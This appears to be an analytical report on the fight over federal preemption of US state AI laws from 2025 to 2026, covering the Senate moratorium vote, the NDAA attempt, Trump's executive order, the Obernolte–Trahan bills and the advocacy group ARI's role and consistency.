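On 30 June, hours before the Senate was due to vote, a coalition of over 130 groups wrote that the exemption would not work. Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI headed the list of signers. The other signers included the NAACP, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and many organisations founded by bereaved parents. Their main argument went as follows:

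1. The new text protected the listed laws only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.
2. Many state laws on child safety and artists' rights exist because of algorithms and AI, so they burden AI by design.
3. The ELVIS Act was a response to AI voice cloning, and its new rules therefore fall mainly on AI companies.
4. A court could find that burden disproportionate, and the act would then lose the protection that the deal was supposed to give it.

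The argument depends on the burden test applying to the whole list of exempted laws. The test could also be read as applying only to the last item, "a body of common law", meaning law made by judges. Arnold and Bullock had argued against that reading the night before, writing that the comma between the list and the burden test "strongly suggests" that the test covers everything in the list. They added that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI in particular, so attaching the test to common law alone would be odd. ARI's press release on the coalition letter referred readers to their analysis.

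R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal and accused opponents of trying to "scare people" about loopholes. It predicted the opposite problem, that states would regulate AI by stretching the exception for general laws. But it did not explain how the ELVIS Act would pass the burden test.

A better defence was available. Courts are reluctant to read a statute in a way that makes its own examples meaningless, and Congress would have named rights of publicity as an example. "Disproportionate" could also mean out of proportion to a law's purpose, rather than heavier on AI than on other technologies. The text's later reference to what a law needs to "reasonably effectuate" its purposes gives this reading some support. A ban on cloning singers' voices could then survive, because it burdens AI no more than protecting singers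 requires.

The coalition was therefore too confident when it called a disproportionate impact "certain". Arnold and Bullock said only that the ELVIS Act would "likely" fail the test. The coalition also said that states would have to prove their laws passed the test, although the text did not assign the burden of proof.

The argument is strongest as a warning about lawsuits. Arnold and Bullock thought companies could probably enforce the moratorium themselves, by suing before a state acted or by raising it as a defence. They compared it to the Airline Deregulation Act, under which courts have let private parties sue to stop states from enforcing preempted laws. Tennessee might have won such a case, but it would have had to defend in court a law that Blackburn thought she had already protected.

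Other opponents objected to the same clause. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, said the deal was "dangerously worse than the original version" because even common law would now have to pass the burden test, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative activist, called the loophole "semi-truck sized".

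### The vote of 1 July

Blackburn withdrew from the deal less than 24 hours after making it. In a statement reprinted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On the night of 30 June she joined Cantwell in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, also sponsored it.

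The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during a 27-hour series of votes on amendments. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, voted to keep it. The Senate then passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy.

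Far fewer senators opposed the moratorium than the 99 who voted to remove it. Cruz had withdrawn the compromise by then, urged the Senate to strip the provision and voted to remove it himself. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes him acknowledging that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". Once the moratorium was going to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote to keep it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said afterwards that party leaders had planned a unanimous vote to reunite Republicans before final passage, and that the opponents' real margin was very small.

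Chilson had an interest in making the defeat look narrow, but Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, who was on the winning side, gave a similar account. He said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

Cruz said the deal could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, which is possible but unproven. Even without her, Hawley, Paul and Johnson would have brought the opponents to 50 votes if the Democrats had stayed united, and Collins could have been the 51st. But some of these senators might have accepted the softer version.

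### Who or what defeated it

Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement". He said those who "hated the moratorium" included China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups". Brown and O'Brien noted that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators. His complaint was partly true, since outside groups did attack the deal within hours, but Meta was also an outside interest and had put money behind his side.

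Other supporters blamed Blackburn. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* said she had "reneged" on a compromise. Doug Kelly, the chief executive of American Edge, repeated the warnings about a patchwork of state laws and about China.

Thierer, who had first proposed the moratorium, thought Republican hostility to large technology companies was the decisive factor. The Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) supports this view, describing weeks of pressure from conservative groups, including the Heritage Foundation. Davis urged Bannon's audience to call their senators and said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral.

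Axios put more weight on the broadband condition, which it said had "backfired" because it let opponents warn that states could lose their internet grants. The condition did give senators from rural states a reason to worry, and it forced Cruz into a rewrite in the last week. But without it the moratorium would probably have failed under the Byrd rule and never reached a vote.

ARI's president, Carson, attributed the moratorium's defeat to the breadth of the opposition. *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (MacKenzie) quotes him as saying that the moratorium had threatened so many popular laws that it "mobilized policymakers, advocates, and people from across the country". He also called freezing state laws without a serious replacement "a political nonstarter", but that does not follow from the vote, since the House had passed such a freeze and the Senate came close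 to keeping a version of it.

Blackburn's reversal is the event that most clearly changed the outcome and the best evidence that advocacy mattered. She abandoned the deal soon after the loophole argument appeared, and the reason she gave was close to the critics' objection. But ARI was one of many groups making that argument, and the Institute for Law & AI was the first to publish it in detail. Songwriters also had more influence with a Tennessee senator than an AI policy group did, and Blackburn had opposed the moratorium before the coalition wrote its letter.

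ARI claims a fairly modest role. It says it "helped to organize" the letters from legislators and advocacy groups and "helped to gather" the petitions, and it claims only the press conference as its own event. Its most distinctive contribution was probably its work with Republican state legislators, since opponents of preemption already had most of the Democratic votes they needed. No public record shows whether this work changed a senator's mind.

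ARI's public statements during the fight were about children, artists and consumers rather than the catastrophic risks that concern its largest known funder. Critics could see this as choosing whatever arguments would work on Republicans. The state laws ARI was defending also mostly deal with those subjects, so one would expect it to talk about them.

"We're still gonna work it", Guthrie said after the vote, "and hopefully we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end."

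## The defense bill of late 2025 and the attempts that followed

The next attempt came in mid-November 2025, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana tried to add preemption to the NDAA, the annual defense bill. On 18 November President Trump called for a single federal standard for AI. A day later Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were "again shopping language" to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

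The House and the Senate had already passed separate versions of the defense bill, and neither mentioned preemption. Scalise was trying to add it while negotiators merged the two, but he published no text. On 2 December, Adams (2025) wrote in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* that the precise language "remains unknown", although he expected the full bill to appear two days later.

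### Opposing a text nobody had published

ARI objected the week the news broke. MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* quotes Gastfriend calling the plan "the worst kind of backroom politics". Gastfriend said a "hastily-drafted" measure threatened state laws that protect young people online, shield artists from deepfakes and support workers facing automation.

In June, opponents had won an argument about wording, in which they could point to the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden" and explain how it might defeat the ELVIS Act. In November they had no wording to analyse, so they attacked the procedure and the general idea of preemption. State legislators asked Congress to keep "any preemption language" that would curtail their work on AI out of the defense bill. They went further than Carson, who had left room for some preemption in June, though their request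 covered only that bill.

This made the coalition easier to hold together, because its members did not have to agree on which state laws mattered most or which exemptions would satisfy them. It also left Scalise's side with little to offer a doubtful Republican, whereas Cruz had at least been able to show Blackburn a list of protected laws.

But the opponents' claims about the measure's effects were guesses. ARI pointed out that nobody had released its scope or length, yet later announced that it "would have banned state AI safeguards". Adams was more careful, writing that the provision could "possibly" make many state child protection laws moot. The final text might have exempted child safety laws, or come with the federal standard Trump wanted. Such a standard might have resolved ARI's main objection from June, that Congress was offering nothing in return.

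Supporters of preemption were also guessing at its effects. In November the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA also made it before anyone knew which state laws would be preempted, and a federal law that displaced only a few of them would presumably save much less.

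### The letters

On 24 November, state legislators sent Congress a letter opposing preemption in the defense bill. ARI publicised it, as it had the June letter. ARI's headline gives 290 signers and its text "over 290", but the party breakdown adds up to 280: 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one Independent. The signers came from 43 states, according to MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*.

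The November letter had more signers than the June one but was less bipartisan. Republicans made up about 37 percent of the signers whose party ARI listed, compared with half in June. Even if the ten or so unlisted signers were all Republicans, fewer Republicans signed than in June. One likely reason is that Trump had publicly demanded a federal standard six days before the November letter, which made signing more awkward for Republicans.

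ARI also directed readers to NoAILawBan.org, a running list of lawmakers and "thought leaders" who had spoken against the proposal. Such a list can be useful when there is no bill to vote on, because hesitant members of Congress can see who has already objected.

Demand Progress organised its own letter from more than 250 organisations, and state attorneys general sent another. ARI's later account of the fight also mentions letters from faith leaders, whistleblowers and unions.

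### Why Scalise dropped it

Scalise told reporters on 2 December that the measure would not go into the defense bill and that Republicans were "looking at other places" to pass it. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) cites a report in The Hill that other Republicans had opposed including it. The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, lists Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia among the objectors. Greene said that "federalism must be preserved".

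Republican opposition is the best-supported explanation, and it fits how the defense bill works. The bill's managers already depend on Democratic votes in the Senate and have little reason to include a provision that also divides their own party. There was no vote this time, so it is impossible to know how many Republicans objected or which objection mattered most.

ARI gave more of the credit to public pressure. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, quotes Carson as saying that the industry had "activated a movement that clapped back" and that Congress had "gotten the message". The coalition probably helped by making the proposal politically harder to support, and the legislators' letter let Republicans in Washington who opposed it point to Republicans at home who agreed. But Scalise stressed that the proposal was still active and could resurface elsewhere, as Grande (2025)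 reported in *State AI Law Ban Cut From Defense Bill As Fight Continues*, and he did not say he had changed his mind about state AI laws. Supporters of preemption kept looking for another route.

Negotiators published the final defense bill on Sunday 7 December, without a preemption provision. The next morning Trump wrote that there "must be only One Rulebook" and promised an executive order that week, according to MeriTalk.

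### Campaign money

Both sides were also preparing to spend on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its offshoot Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy, which cost nearly twice ARI's 2024 revenue.

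Carson, meanwhile, was setting up a rival, Public First, with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. It supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Carson was lobbying members of Congress through ARI while helping to build an organisation that could spend money for or against them. ARI and Public First are legally separate, but a member of Congress lobbied by ARI would have had reason to think about both.

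Neither campaign accounts for the outcome in December 2025. Industry had more money but lost, and Public First was too new to have affected any election. Money may matter more in the fights after the defense bill, because members of Congress now have to consider two well-funded groups with opposite demands.

### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" also lose access to their "non-deployment" funds, the part of their BEAD broadband grants left after they pay to build networks. The Markup expected California to be hit hardest because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016 (*State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025).

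An executive order can direct federal lawyers and agencies, but it is not a statute and cannot cancel a state law. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. The funding condition is also open to challenge because Congress created the grants and had just refused to attach a similar condition to new broadband money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

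The order could still influence states without a court victory, because lawsuits are expensive to defend and it is hard for a state to budget when it might lose a grant. Colorado is the best example. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over its 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced the act with a narrower law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado's legislature had postponed the act before Trump signed the order, and businesses in the state had been asking for changes. The federal lawsuit added to the pressure, but it is unclear how much difference it made.

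Other states kept legislating. Connecticut passed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Under implied preemption, a court infers that federal law displaces state law even though Congress never said so. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives companies an agency's reading of the law, but judges can read the law differently. By the end of November 2026, the order had produced no court ruling through either the commission's theory or the task force.

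On 20 March 2026 the White House also went back to Congress, publishing a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Carson called the framework "Mad Max for the AI industry" in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. He was most disturbed that it combined a ban on state laws with advice against new "open-ended" liability when AI harms children. ARI considered the proposed standard too weak to replace state laws.

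### State laws on the most powerful models

By then several states were regulating the risks that have long concerned ARI's largest known funder. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, days after Trump's order. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models, and it has since become law.

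These laws changed the argument about a patchwork. They apply to a handful of very large companies, so the small-business complaint against Colorado's act largely doesn't apply to them. Their requirements are also similar, which makes it easier for companies to comply with all three and for Congress to write one federal version.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had once said Congress could not "preempt something with nothing", spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before persuading Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says she was motivated by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities. They published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026.

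The draft would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

ARI had started campaigning before the draft appeared. In May it launched a petition in Massachusetts with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode, Design It for Us and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible. The petition had more than 4,000 signatures by the time ARI began advertising in Trahan's district, the same week the draft came out. The two advertisements, "Amazing Grace" and "Protect Our Rights", told constituents to call her and sign the petition at NoBigTechImmunity.com. MacKenzie reported in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*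 that Carson said "Big Tech and the Trump Administration would love to see a Democrat" advance their plan.

Trahan was a sensible target because a bill without a Democratic sponsor would have looked much more like the failed attempts of 2025. But the campaign asked voters to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation", even though the draft's freeze applied only to laws about developing models.

Once the draft was public, Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the bill turned the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling", according to ArcaMax. States can exceed the minimum rules set by a federal floor but cannot go beyond a ceiling. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states then wrote to Congress to oppose the draft. In their letter, quoted in MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*, they warned that the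 freeze could block laws about models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, and laws against building AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers.

### Did ARI keep to its conditions?

In June 2025 Carson had asked for preemption of a targeted set of laws, together with a federal framework. The draft arguably met both conditions. It imposed federal duties on the companies building the most powerful models, left laws about the use of AI largely alone, and expired after three years. If so, ARI's opposition suggests its conditions were a way to sound reasonable while rejecting every actual bill. ARI's decision to campaign before it could read the text supports that suspicion.

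ARI's defenders can answer that the draft's freeze on state laws was broader than the federal duties it created. Those duties dealt with catastrophic risks from large developers, but the freeze covered state laws about developing any AI model. A state could have lost a rule on training data without any federal rule to replace it. Haykel's white paper had asked for federal rules that protected the public in similar ways, and a duty to disclose catastrophic risks does not replace a law against discrimination.

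This second reading is stronger for the June draft, if courts would have read "targeting the development of AI models" as broadly as the legislators feared. That was disputed, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override even the new state laws on frontier models. The legislators also overstated their case by writing that the draft had no federal framework to replace state protections, since it had one for catastrophic risk.

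The sponsors' next version, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is a better test. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with a much narrower preemption clause and more detailed federal rules. The table compares it with the earlier proposals.

| Proposal | State laws affected | Duration | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI | Ten years, later five | None |
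| Draft of June 2026 | Laws targeting the development of AI models | Three years | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on developers concerning frontier-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No end date | Published safety plans, yearly audits, incident reports and emergency powers |

The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties increase with a developer's revenue and spending on AI. The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly defined as an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The preemption clause targets California's SB 53,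 New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The clause preserves generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors and rules for businesses that use AI.

This comes close to what ARI had said it could accept, and ARI's tone changed. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the revisions but objected that state laws would lose force at once, while the market for independent verifiers would take years to develop. His concern about the gap is reasonable, since the bill allows 180 days just to write the licensing rules. He also wanted an end date for the preemption, feared that loose drafting would catch laws protecting patients and consumers, and disliked letting developers make the first decision on releasing a dangerous model. ARI also criticised the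 lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

These are requests for changes to a bill, so it is harder to claim that ARI would reject any preemption bill. But Carson's complaint about a federal ceiling is harder to reconcile with the 2025 white paper. Haykel had acknowledged that preemption could give developers consistent rules, and only a ceiling makes rules consistent. If ARI now insists on a floor, it has in practice withdrawn that concession.

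### Where things stood in December 2026

Trahan has since moved towards ARI's position. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that uses "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. About 130 groups had asked for a strong federal floor in a letter published by Check My Ads opposing the June draft. Under floor preemption, someone would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective", which is hard when it is stricter in one respect and looser in another. Companies that wanted a single set of rules would gain much less from the revised bill.

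By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text, and the FRONTIER Act had not become law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Unless Congress passes the act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

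The next defense bill was also moving through Congress. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). When Broadband Breakfast reviewed the main attempts to override state AI laws on 29 November, it listed the executive order, the White House framework and the FTC's proposed statement, but no addition to the defense bill. Leaders can still add one late, but by 29 November 2025 Scalise's attempt had already been public for more than a week.
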